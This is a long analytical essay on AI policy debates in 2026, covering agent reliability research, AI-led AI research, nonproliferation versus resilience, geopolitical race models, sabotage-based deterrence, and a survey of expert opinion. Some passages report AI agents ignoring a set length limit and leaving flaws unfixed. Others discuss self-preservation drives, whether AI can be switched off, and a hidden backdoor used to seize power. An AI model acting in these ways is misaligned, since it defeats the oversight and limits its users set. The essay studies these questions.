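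The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year before, at the low end of the range for the past two years. This counts against predictions that AI would have transformed the economy by now, but it is consistent with either a slow transformation or a fast one that is about to begin.

### Whether companies can leave agents alone

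Companies that hold back from using AI may know something about its limits that its developers don't. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure one such limit, unreliability, separately from ability. If an agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time always fails at the same tasks, a company can give those tasks to people. But if it has a 30 percent chance of failing at any task, someone has to check all its work.

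An ordinary accuracy score is the same in both cases. Rabanser and colleagues instead run each task several times and score its consistency as

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always fails at the same tasks scores 1 on every task. An agent with a 30 percent chance of failing at any task scores only 0.16 over many runs.

They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks involved airline customer service and general assistance, such as finding information on the web. Their twelve measures also covered how well agents handled reworded instructions and failing tools, how well they judged their own success, and how much harm their mistakes did. Accuracy rose sharply over those two years, but Narayanan told the ICML audience that reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

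That figure understates the progress. Most models already coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, so their scores on those measures had little room to rise. The overall score also leaves out safety, where the newest models broke the rules much less often. An agent also loses points for reaching the same right answer by a different route, which would matter more to an auditor than to a customer.

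More worryingly, agents still often failed at tasks they had completed on another run. On the general tasks, they also got no better at telling their successes from their failures. The leading models of late 2026 are newer than any in the study, and on *Humanity's First Exam* the best ones were fairly dependable outside particular blind spots. But that exam consists of short questions, and an agent that works for hours has many more chances to go wrong.

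An agent that fails unpredictably one time in ten can still be a useful assistant, because a person checks its work. Narayanan concludes that, for now, companies can combine only two of three things: a general-purpose agent, high stakes and full automation. If he is right, better average performance will do little to speed up automation in hospitals or banks until the failures become predictable.

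### AI that does AI research

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this pattern could break. In his keynote, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs. His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Leading laboratories are openly trying to achieve this, and forecasts of explosive progress depend on it.

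One estimate suggests that the automation of AI research is getting closer. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the rise is more informative than the exact level.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) estimates that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If the doubling continued at this rate, a model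 would have an even chance of completing a three-month project, or about 500 working hours, by early 2028.

The 27-hour figure is based on a 50% success rate, which is a low standard for work that nobody checks, and it comes from tasks with checkable answers. Narayanan expects AI to improve fastest on such tasks. But METR also found models improving on tasks that are hard to score, so it is riskier to assume that judgment will stay a human specialty.

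In an August 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan also apply Amdahl's law to AI research. If Claude's 26 percent is a share of the researchers' time, doing that part a hundred times as fast would make the whole only 1.35 times as fast. At 90 percent, the whole would be 9 times as fast, and at 99 percent, 50 times. The pace therefore depends mostly on the remaining work that AI can't do.

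Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried to find out what that part might be. They took the central question from each of two papers submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public, so an agent couldn't look up the answer. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, extra computing power and web access. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions.

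They gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1, both clear rejections. The agents did almost all the engineering on their own, including hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents lacked judgment. The one studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting the change in the data, found that none worked and argued that no method could, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". An AI reviewer available to the agents never accepted a draft and raised many of the flaws the experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both left more than half of their credit unspent and ignored the limit on the paper's length. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated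 the data experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it made many of the same mistakes, except that it used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on their own answers, so the experiment doesn't show how a person would have done in six days. The core team admits that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Bias probably doesn't explain grades this low, especially as the AI reviewer made similar criticisms. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and the result applies only to the models available in mid-2026.

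That agreement also suggests a way past the obstacle. If AI can recognize bad research, developers could use its verdicts as a reward to train agents to do better. Nobody knows yet whether this would work, because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have judged them correctly. Companies might also make rapid progress without open-ended research, by letting agents improve anything a computer can score. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to make AI cheaper and faster but not to cause an explosion. They have little evidence for that yet, and they say they will watch what happens.

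### The case against the thesis

Even if AI learned to improve itself, Narayanan and Kapoor would expect delays outside the laboratory. A new drug, for example, would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, considers self-improvement central to the dispute and was surprised that their original essay hardly mentioned it. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in 2025 that self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful systems lie outside the technology. But they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself.

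The best argument against the skeptics is that many of the later speed limits come from people, who take time to learn a tool, trust it and reorganize an office around it. An AI system that could do a whole job would be more like a new employee than an electric motor, because a company could add it without rebuilding the factory. New firms could also start with AI staff and take customers from slower ones. Narayanan and Kapoor mention investors who buy dental practices or accounting firms to rebuild them around AI, and say it is too early to tell whether this is more than hype.

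Narayanan answers that factory owners also hoped for a drop-in replacement and were disappointed. He adds that societies can require human control by law. The second reply turns a prediction into a recommendation, because it works only if governments choose to keep people in charge.

Another complaint is that nobody can test the thesis, and its defenders have invited this criticism. They call the thesis "almost tautological" to anyone who shares their understanding of how technology affects society. When proponents of *AI 2027* asked what the world would look like in 2027, the defenders answered that it would be much like 2025, and they decline to describe 2035 or 2045. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* objects that if the view allows for AI that can replace people in much of what they do within a few decades, "normal" is the wrong word. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests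 that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may explain its readership but isn't evidence against the thesis.

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections. AFP reported in October 2026 that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. In Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points.

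Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, but only narrowly. They should give it up if bots clearly outperform human forecasters. They could keep it by letting the humans use AI, as they sometimes suggest, but then people could always match the bots by copying their answers. The claim that AI will change society slowly would face a harder test if companies let AI make high-stakes decisions soon after it became able to, or if productivity growth rose far above its past range.

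### Resilience instead of prevention

If harm comes mainly from how people use AI, governments should concentrate on use. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They oppose most nonproliferation measures, which try to limit who can have powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning models that anyone can download. They think competitors would catch up within months, and that relying on a few tightly controlled models would leave everyone exposed if one failed or leaked. They prefer paying people to find security flaws, helping hospitals and power grids defend themselves, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

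They also reject policies that depend on estimates of P(doom). An insurer can calculate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Nobody has a comparable record or model for an AI catastrophe. The objection applies to Bostrom's and Jones's calculations, which can help determine how much risk is worth taking but not how likely a catastrophe is.

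The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the skeptics' account of slow economic change but still wants the government to be able to keep dangerous models off the market. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) replies to him and concedes that an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organization to adapt. This is a serious problem for the skeptics' policy because, by their own account, schools and small hospitals will adopt better defenses slowly, while a criminal can use a new model the day it comes out.

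Their case for resilience therefore depends on a separate claim that new capabilities help defenders at least as much as attackers. They point out that automated tools have found software flaws at superhuman scale for years, and that defenders benefited because they could search their own systems first. They admit that earlier transitions were painful, with teenagers bringing down major websites, and that the US government is bad at the coordination resilience requires. Thompson agrees with them about speed but disagrees about restrictions, so doubt about speed can't be the deciding reason for their safety policy. Evidence that attackers were gaining a lasting advantage would do more to change that policy than evidence about speed.

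Builders would welcome Narayanan and Kapoor's opposition to licensing, but not the taxes on AI companies that the two suggest to support journalism and the arts. Ethicists get much of what they want, because the two think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, surveillance and the concentration of power are far more important than catastrophic scenarios. A review in the legal journal Jotwell adds that their argument isn't a reason to oppose laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs. Humanists can agree with Narayanan that a world in which AI owned companies and fired people would be dystopian even if the AI were perfectly aligned.

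Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals would give safety advocates incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more money for research on risks, but no way to stop a dangerous system before its release. Resilience is also no help against a disaster that leaves no survivors. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to promote competition, including through open models, though they admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control.

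## Geopolitical realists and relative power between states

The decisive concern for geopolitical realists is which state gains power over the others through AI. They take less comfort than Narayanan and Kapoor do from the slow pace of change, because an army that adopts AI slowly might lose a war, while a hospital that does so treats its patients a little less well than it could.

Realism is a school of thought in international relations which holds that states have to protect themselves, because no world government will do it for them and no state can be sure what another intends. Realists pay close attention to the difference between absolute gains, which improve a state's own position, and relative gains, which improve its position compared with a rival's. Suppose a trade agreement would make one country 3 percent richer and its rival 6 percent richer. The first country's government would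 sign if it looked at absolute gains, because its people would be better off, but it might refuse if it looked at relative gains, because the rival could spend the extra money on weapons.

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of the security dilemma in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The dilemma arises when the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. A country that fears invasion buys tanks, its neighbor responds by buying some too, and both end up poorer and no safer, although neither wanted to attack. A fortress would worry the neighbor less because it can't be used to invade. Jervis thought the danger was greatest when attacking is easier than defending and outsiders can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

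AI meets at least one of these conditions. From a satellite, a data center that trains a model to design drugs looks like one that trains a model to design weapons. Researchers disagree about whether AI also favors attackers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that it often does, because an engineered virus would spread before anyone had a vaccine, and power grids may run outdated software for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automated bug-finding to help defenders at least as much. Both could be right, since a web browser that updates itself every few weeks is much easier to defend than a water treatment plant.

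Geopolitical realists expect AI to determine which states are powerful. They argue that nobody can enforce an agreement to hold back, so a state that doesn't lead will have to accept the leader's terms.

The realists' premise about power is open to doubt. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries have risen by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, more than by inventing it first. He says the United States overtook Britain largely because it trained far more ordinary engineers. If AI follows this pattern, a lead of a few months in the best models is worth little. Realists who want to move fast therefore have to argue that a superintelligence would do the engineers' work itself, which makes their urgency depend on much the same forecast as the safety advocates' fear.

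### Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on alignment at OpenAI until the company fired him in 2024. That June he published an essay, *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*. He extended trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". Companies could then run millions of copies of it as AI researchers, which might fit a decade of progress into a year. A state that controlled the result would soon have weapons decades ahead of everyone else's. Aschenbrenner compared this to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with far better technology defeated Iraq's large army in about 100 hours of ground fighting.

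Amadori, Behrens and colleagues call this way of thinking the dominance doctrine in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*. On this view, once AI systems do most AI research, the leader's systems improve faster than anyone else's, so even a small lead keeps growing. The leader eventually gains a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to disable its rivals' defenses with little effort or risk to itself.

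Aschenbrenner wanted American laboratories to guard their models and algorithms against Chinese spies, and he wanted the United States and its allies to build the largest data centers on their own soil. He expected the government to take charge of AI development before superintelligence arrived. He also argued that a lead makes AI safer, because a country two years ahead, unlike one two months ahead, can spend some months on alignment at the critical moment. With that lead, he thought, the democracies could offer China a share of the benefits in exchange for limits on dangerous uses.

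The claim about safety is plausible but depends on whether the leader would use its lead for safety. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted days or weeks. American companies also race each other, so a large lead over China does not slow the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic unless the government takes charge, as Aschenbrenner expected.

The plan also gives China a reason to act early. A government that expects a rival to dominate it within two years has little to lose by attacking the rival's data centers now. Hendrycks and colleagues cite precedents from the nuclear age. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program.

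Victory might not save democracy either. Amadori and colleagues warn that whoever controls a superintelligence could overthrow their own government, perhaps through a backdoor that a single engineer inserted. Some of them work for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, but the point is serious for anyone who wants America to win because it is a democracy.

### Deterrence by sabotage

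Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, a data company with military contracts. They think an American crash program to build superintelligence would provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. They also reject a voluntary halt, because armies want the same capabilities that would trigger the halt, and nobody could verify that a rival had stopped.

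*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes an alternative called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the mutual assured destruction that restrained nuclear powers. Suppose China sees that an American project is close to superintelligence. If the Americans lose control of it, everyone is in danger, and if they keep control, China is at their mercy. Either way, China has a strong reason to sabotage the project, and the United States has the same reason to sabotage a Chinese one. If both governments understand this, neither tries to build superintelligence.

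The sabotage could escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying, then secretly spoil training runs using hackers or insiders, then openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants. Missile strikes on data centers would come later, though Hendrycks and colleagues think they would probably be unnecessary. Burying the data centers would offer limited protection because insiders could still sabotage the project. Construction would also take three to five times as long, and the project could cost several hundred billion dollars.

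To keep the standoff stable, governments would tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular acts, and would build large data centers far from cities. Inspectors would distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. Some inspectors might be AI systems that report only whether a site complies, to avoid revealing secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues also want AI chips tracked to keep them from terrorists, and more chips made in the United States. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades, but they hope it will give states time to build the trust and verification they need to develop stronger AI safely.

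*Against racing to AGI* (2025) regards deterrence as a promising alternative to a race but finds weaknesses in MAIM. Sabotage could lead to war, and it would probably slow AI rather than stop it permanently. If projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only threat left would be missiles, which would make the standoff very unstable.

Hendrycks and colleagues have partial answers. They never promised a permanent halt, and governments that have agreed on what each step means are less likely to start a war by accident. To deal with fortified data centers, they propose an understanding like the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses. But such an understanding takes a good deal of cooperation, which weakens the appeal of a plan meant to need very little.

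Another difficulty is knowing when to act. Unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, the training run that leads to superintelligence may look much like the one before it. A state with no clear threshold might attack an ordinary commercial project or wait until it is too late. Inspectors could count chips but might miss a better algorithm that runs on the same chips.

Secrecy also makes sabotage a weaker deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, which gives saboteurs cover. But a company that blames a failed run on a software bug will try again, so undetected sabotage can slow a rival down but can't deter it.

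### The race as a game

A small game with invented numbers makes the disagreement more precise. Two states each decide whether to race toward superintelligence or hold back. If they avoid a catastrophe, a shared lead is worth 4 to each, winning is worth 10 and losing costs 8. A catastrophe costs both of them 100. When both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the race is worth 1 on average if nothing goes wrong. The risk of catastrophe is 1 percent if both hold back, 5 percent if one races and 10 percent if both do. A state's expected payoff is

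(1 − r)·v − 100r

where r is the risk of catastrophe and v is what the state can expect without one. For two states that hold back, this gives 0.99 × 4 − 1 = 2.96. The table also shows what happens if a state racing alone creates a 10 percent risk instead.

| What the state does | Payoff if a lone racer creates a 5% risk | Payoff if a lone racer creates a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back, and so does its rival | 2.96 | 2.96 |
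| Races while its rival holds back | 4.5 | −1 |
| Holds back while its rival races | −12.6 | −17.2 |
| Races, and so does its rival | −9.1 | −9.1 |

At a 5 percent risk, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing yields 4.5 rather than 2.96 if the rival holds back, and −9.1 rather than −12.6 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get −9.1, although both would prefer the 2.96 each gets if neither races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and realists argue that a promise to hold back is worthless here unless someone can enforce it.

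At a 10 percent risk, a state that races alone gets −1, so holding back becomes the best response to a rival that holds back. An agreement could then last without an enforcer. But racing is still the best response to a rival that races, so each state should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 67 percent chance that its rival will too. Jervis used a similar story, in which hunters can catch a stag together, but any of them may chase a hare instead if they doubt the others.

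With these numbers, the decision about whether to race changes when a lone racer's risk passes 6.4 percent. Two advisers with the same goals for their country could therefore disagree about racing because one puts that risk at 5 percent and the other at 8 percent.

The harm a catastrophe would do matters too. In the version with a 5 percent risk, if that harm exceeded 170, or about 21 times the harm of losing, a state should hold back whatever its rival did, because holding back would halve the danger. Many people would say that extinction is far more than 21 times as bad as losing to China. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that extinction was less bad than losing.

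However, a worse catastrophe doesn't always make racing less attractive. In the version with a 10 percent risk, a state whose rival is racing faces the same danger whether or not it races too, so the severity of the catastrophe doesn't affect its choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which competitors race however large the shared disaster would be. The case for holding back therefore depends on both how bad the catastrophe would be and how much one state's restraint reduces the danger.

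Concern for relative gains makes restraint harder. A state that cared only about the gap between its own payoff and its rival's would treat a shared catastrophe as a tie and always race. Even a mild concern for relative gains is enough to spoil an agreement. If a state counts each point its rival loses as a fifth of a point for itself, then in the version with a 10 percent risk, racing against a rival that holds back is worth 2.44, while also holding back is worth 2.37.

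The threat of sabotage weakens the incentive to race. In the version with a 5 percent risk, if a lone racer whose project fails through sabotage ends up with nothing, racing becomes worse than holding back once the chance of sabotage exceeds 34 percent. But if sabotage merely returned both states to their shared lead, a state would lose nothing by trying, so MAIM works only if sabotage leaves the racer worse off than if it had not raced.

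### Leads, hostility and trust

Real states can also choose how many precautions to take. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a race between teams that give up safety for speed. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model, each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing.

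Take two teams that know each other's capability, and let Δ be the leader's advantage. Let winning be worth 1 and losing be worth 1 − e, where e measures how hostile the teams are. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)·s. The follower therefore gives up as long as the leader's safety is no higher than

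s = Δ/e

With a lead of 0.2 and complete hostility (e = 1), the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Doubling the lead or halving the hostility would cut that to 60 percent. The model supports Aschenbrenner's view that a longer lead allows more caution. But a state that gets its lead by treating its rival as a mortal enemy may lose as much safety from the added hostility as it gains from the lead.

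Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can rise when teams know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows its rival is close behind cuts more corners. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead study information about whether a rival has stopped. They model two companies and note that the results may also apply to states such as the United States and China. In the model, progress raises a company's profits but also the risk of a disaster that ends everyone's profits for good. If another month of work would raise all future profits by 3 percent, a company whose rival stood still would continue as long as that month's risk of disaster was below 3 percent.

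If each company can see at once when the other stops, the race ends by the time the risk reaches that level, because a company that stops knows its rival will see this and stop too. If each is slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may keep going until the disaster happens. They are certain to do so if each strongly suspects the other of being a fanatic who will never stop. At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can even do harm for a while, because each company prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped first. Inspectors under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) are therefore more useful for confirming a halt than for reporting how far ahead a rival is, and they have to confirm it quickly.

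Some leaders of AI companies say they would pause if their competitors did. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too and replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Their answers fit the version of the game in which the obstacle is a lack of trust. Heads of government may disagree, although Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

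### How close the contest is

Computing power is the easiest part of the contest to measure. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. They used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate how much electricity the site can supply to its chips, and combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, had about 14 times as much computing power.

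The gap has since widened. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the American site at 1,475,000 H100s by November 27, which lowered Horinger's capacity to about 5.5 percent of Colossus 2's. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 in early 2028, less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now.

Comparing single sites exaggerates the difference between the United States and China. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese data centers may match or slightly exceed Horinger, and several AI companies share Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and 10 percent to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. China also depends heavily on foreign chips. Smuggled ones may have made up about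 a third of its computing power by the end of 2025.

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares China with the G7 countries and their partners. It finds that China dominates critical raw materials and connected devices and leads in energy, while the G7 group dominates chips, cloud computing and digital services. It rates the two sides' AI models as equal.

If models are equal despite such a large gap in computing power, more chips give a smaller lead in quality than Aschenbrenner's argument assumes. Chips still affect how many copies of a model a country can run, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect a nation's power to depend on both the quality of its models and the number of copies. On this evidence, China isn't about to dominate the United States through hardware, but its models could still be close enough in quality to make American companies hurry.

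The Chinese government has described AI as both a contest and a matter for cooperation. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, called AI a new focus of international competition and set the goal of making China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in October 2023, states that all countries have an equal right to develop AI and opposes blocs that obstruct other countries from doing so. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organization for cooperation on AI and warned that the technology could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

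A realist would say that trailing countries usually favor rules that restrain the leader. That may well explain part of China's position, but a state can keep an agreement it made for selfish reasons. In the version of the game that depends on trust, both states hold back out of self-interest.

People in the Chinese industry disagree about how far behind they are. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that a Huawei executive said in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions and that Chinese models rivaled American ones. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that Chinese technology leaders were lowering expectations by January 2026. That month, Justin Lin, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company a less than 20 percent chance of overtaking the leading American laboratories within three to five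 years. Lin's estimate is more believable, since Huawei wants customers for its chips, and it fits Epoch AI's figures better.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In December 2026, fear of China became a reason to slow AI research. *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and leave any further work to a small team in contact with the agency. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that it is unclear whether all the laboratories complied. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. The agency pushed back on the reports that it had asked for a pause, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

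In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies announced no pause. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. They also pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

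In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure of dangerous findings but opposes pausing or slowing the research. She argues that people trust a code because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. She also argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause at home wouldn't stop an adversary from making them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers without such an interest would agree with her about open testing.

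Both positions depend on a guess about foreign rivals. The officials worried that China would steal the results, while Goldwasser expects others to find them independently. A pause gives banks and governments time to change their systems if a rival would need two years to find the results, but it mostly keeps the defenders ignorant if the rival would need only two months. China's smaller chip supply suggests the longer time, but its strong models suggest the shorter.

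Goldwasser's argument is also easier to accept for codes than for other dangerous research, because a replacement for the weak codes already exists, while nothing comparable exists for a new way to make a virus more deadly. Even with codes, switching can't protect messages that a spy agency has already recorded and can decrypt later.

VandeHei reports that the government has also rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and he compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, national security officials have already limited AI companies in ways that safety advocates could not get through Congress.

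### Whether talk of a race creates one

Critics say that people who warn of a race help start it. In Carnegie Council's *Geopolitics in an Era of AGI* (2025), Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council compares the contest with China to the Manhattan Project. The United States built the atomic bomb because it wrongly believed that Germany was close to having one. Similarly, John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap", claiming that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs soon showed that the United States was well ahead, but it still went on to build about a thousand new missiles, and the Soviet Union later built up its own force.

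In the version of the game where a lone racer creates a 10 percent risk, talk can do this kind of harm. A state that is 80 percent sure its rival will hold back should hold back as well. If speeches about a ruthless enemy lower its confidence to 60 percent, it should race. Its rival then has a good reason to race too, which makes the speeches look accurate. In the version with a 5 percent risk, both states race whatever anyone says.

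Realists can reply that China named AI as a field of international competition in 2017, years before most of the American speeches, and that keeping quiet wouldn't stop a determined rival. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the contest is only rhetoric, but it doesn't justify exaggeration. A politician who says that China is about to overtake the United States in computing power repeats the mistake of the missile gap, because the evidence suggests otherwise.

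### How "beat China" can support opposite policies

People cite "beat China" in support of opposite policies on regulation and chip exports. That doesn't by itself discredit realism, since people can share a goal and disagree about how to reach it. Whether to sell chips to China depends partly on whether Chinese companies that can't buy American chips fall behind or learn to make their own sooner. The goal of beating China doesn't answer that question, so an argument for a policy also needs evidence about its likely effects. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* predicts that China's shortage will get worse and argues for keeping the export controls.

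People who cite competition with China can also have a different decisive concern. If China gave up the contest and inspectors could confirm it, a realist would lose the main reason for haste and could accept much stricter rules at home. Someone who still opposed every safety test would be a builder who had cited China because the argument was useful.

People on the Manhattan Project were in a similar position. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined because he feared a German bomb, and he left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up trying to build one. Nearly all of his colleagues stayed, some hoping to end the war with Japan and others wanting to see whether the bomb would work.

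## Whether expert and public opinion divides along these lines

Commentators who divide the AI debate into factions mostly classify company leaders, campaigners and professors who hold strong views. Ordinary researchers and voters may combine the same opinions differently. Survey researchers can check this by looking for clusters of beliefs, which are opinions that people tend to hold together.

Opinions can cluster without dividing people into camps. Tall people tend to weigh more, for example, but people don't come in two distinct sizes, because most are in the middle. To show that opinion on AI divides into camps, researchers would also have to find that few people hold mixed or moderate views. And they would have to ask about every camp's concern, since no analysis can find a division that the questions leave out.

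### Tool or agent

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning and asked how far they agreed with nine statements. Their answers formed two clusters. Respondents in the first tended to see AI as a controllable tool. They expected future systems to have no goals of their own, thought people could always turn off a system that behaved badly, and considered the catastrophic risks overstated. Those in the second tended to see AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives toward self-preservation and control. The first group generally wanted AGI sooner than the second.

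The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the share of all respondents who agreed.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 43% |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 35% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 37% |
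| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 51% |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 27% |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 77% |

Safety researchers differ clearly from the others on the off switch but only a little on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, even though that belief helps define the "agent" cluster. The clusters also overlap. Since 43 percent called the risks overstated and 77 percent (78 in Field's abstract) thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

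Opinions didn't cluster at the extremes either. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers vary, was between 1.03 and 1.32 for the nine statements. Answers spread evenly over the five options would give 1.41, and two equal blocs at opposite ends would give 2. Two milder blocs, one answering "disagree" and the other "agree", would give 1. Field's figures are therefore compatible with a division, but not a very deep one.

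Field took the statements from objections to AI safety that researchers had raised in earlier interviews, so the answers mostly show whether respondents agree with the safety advocates. The respondents' own comments were more varied. One wrote that the most pressing risk was corporations using AI unethically, and another complained that the United States was restricting AI while enemy nations overtook it. The first sounds like an ethicist and the second like a geopolitical realist, but neither concern was among the nine statements.

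The least worried respondents knew the least about safety research. "Instrumental convergence" is the safety advocates' term for the claim that most goals give a system reasons to gain power and avoid shutdown. About 63 percent of the sample had never heard of it or knew only the name. "Scalable oversight" refers to methods for supervising systems more capable than people. Among those who knew the term at least fairly well, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

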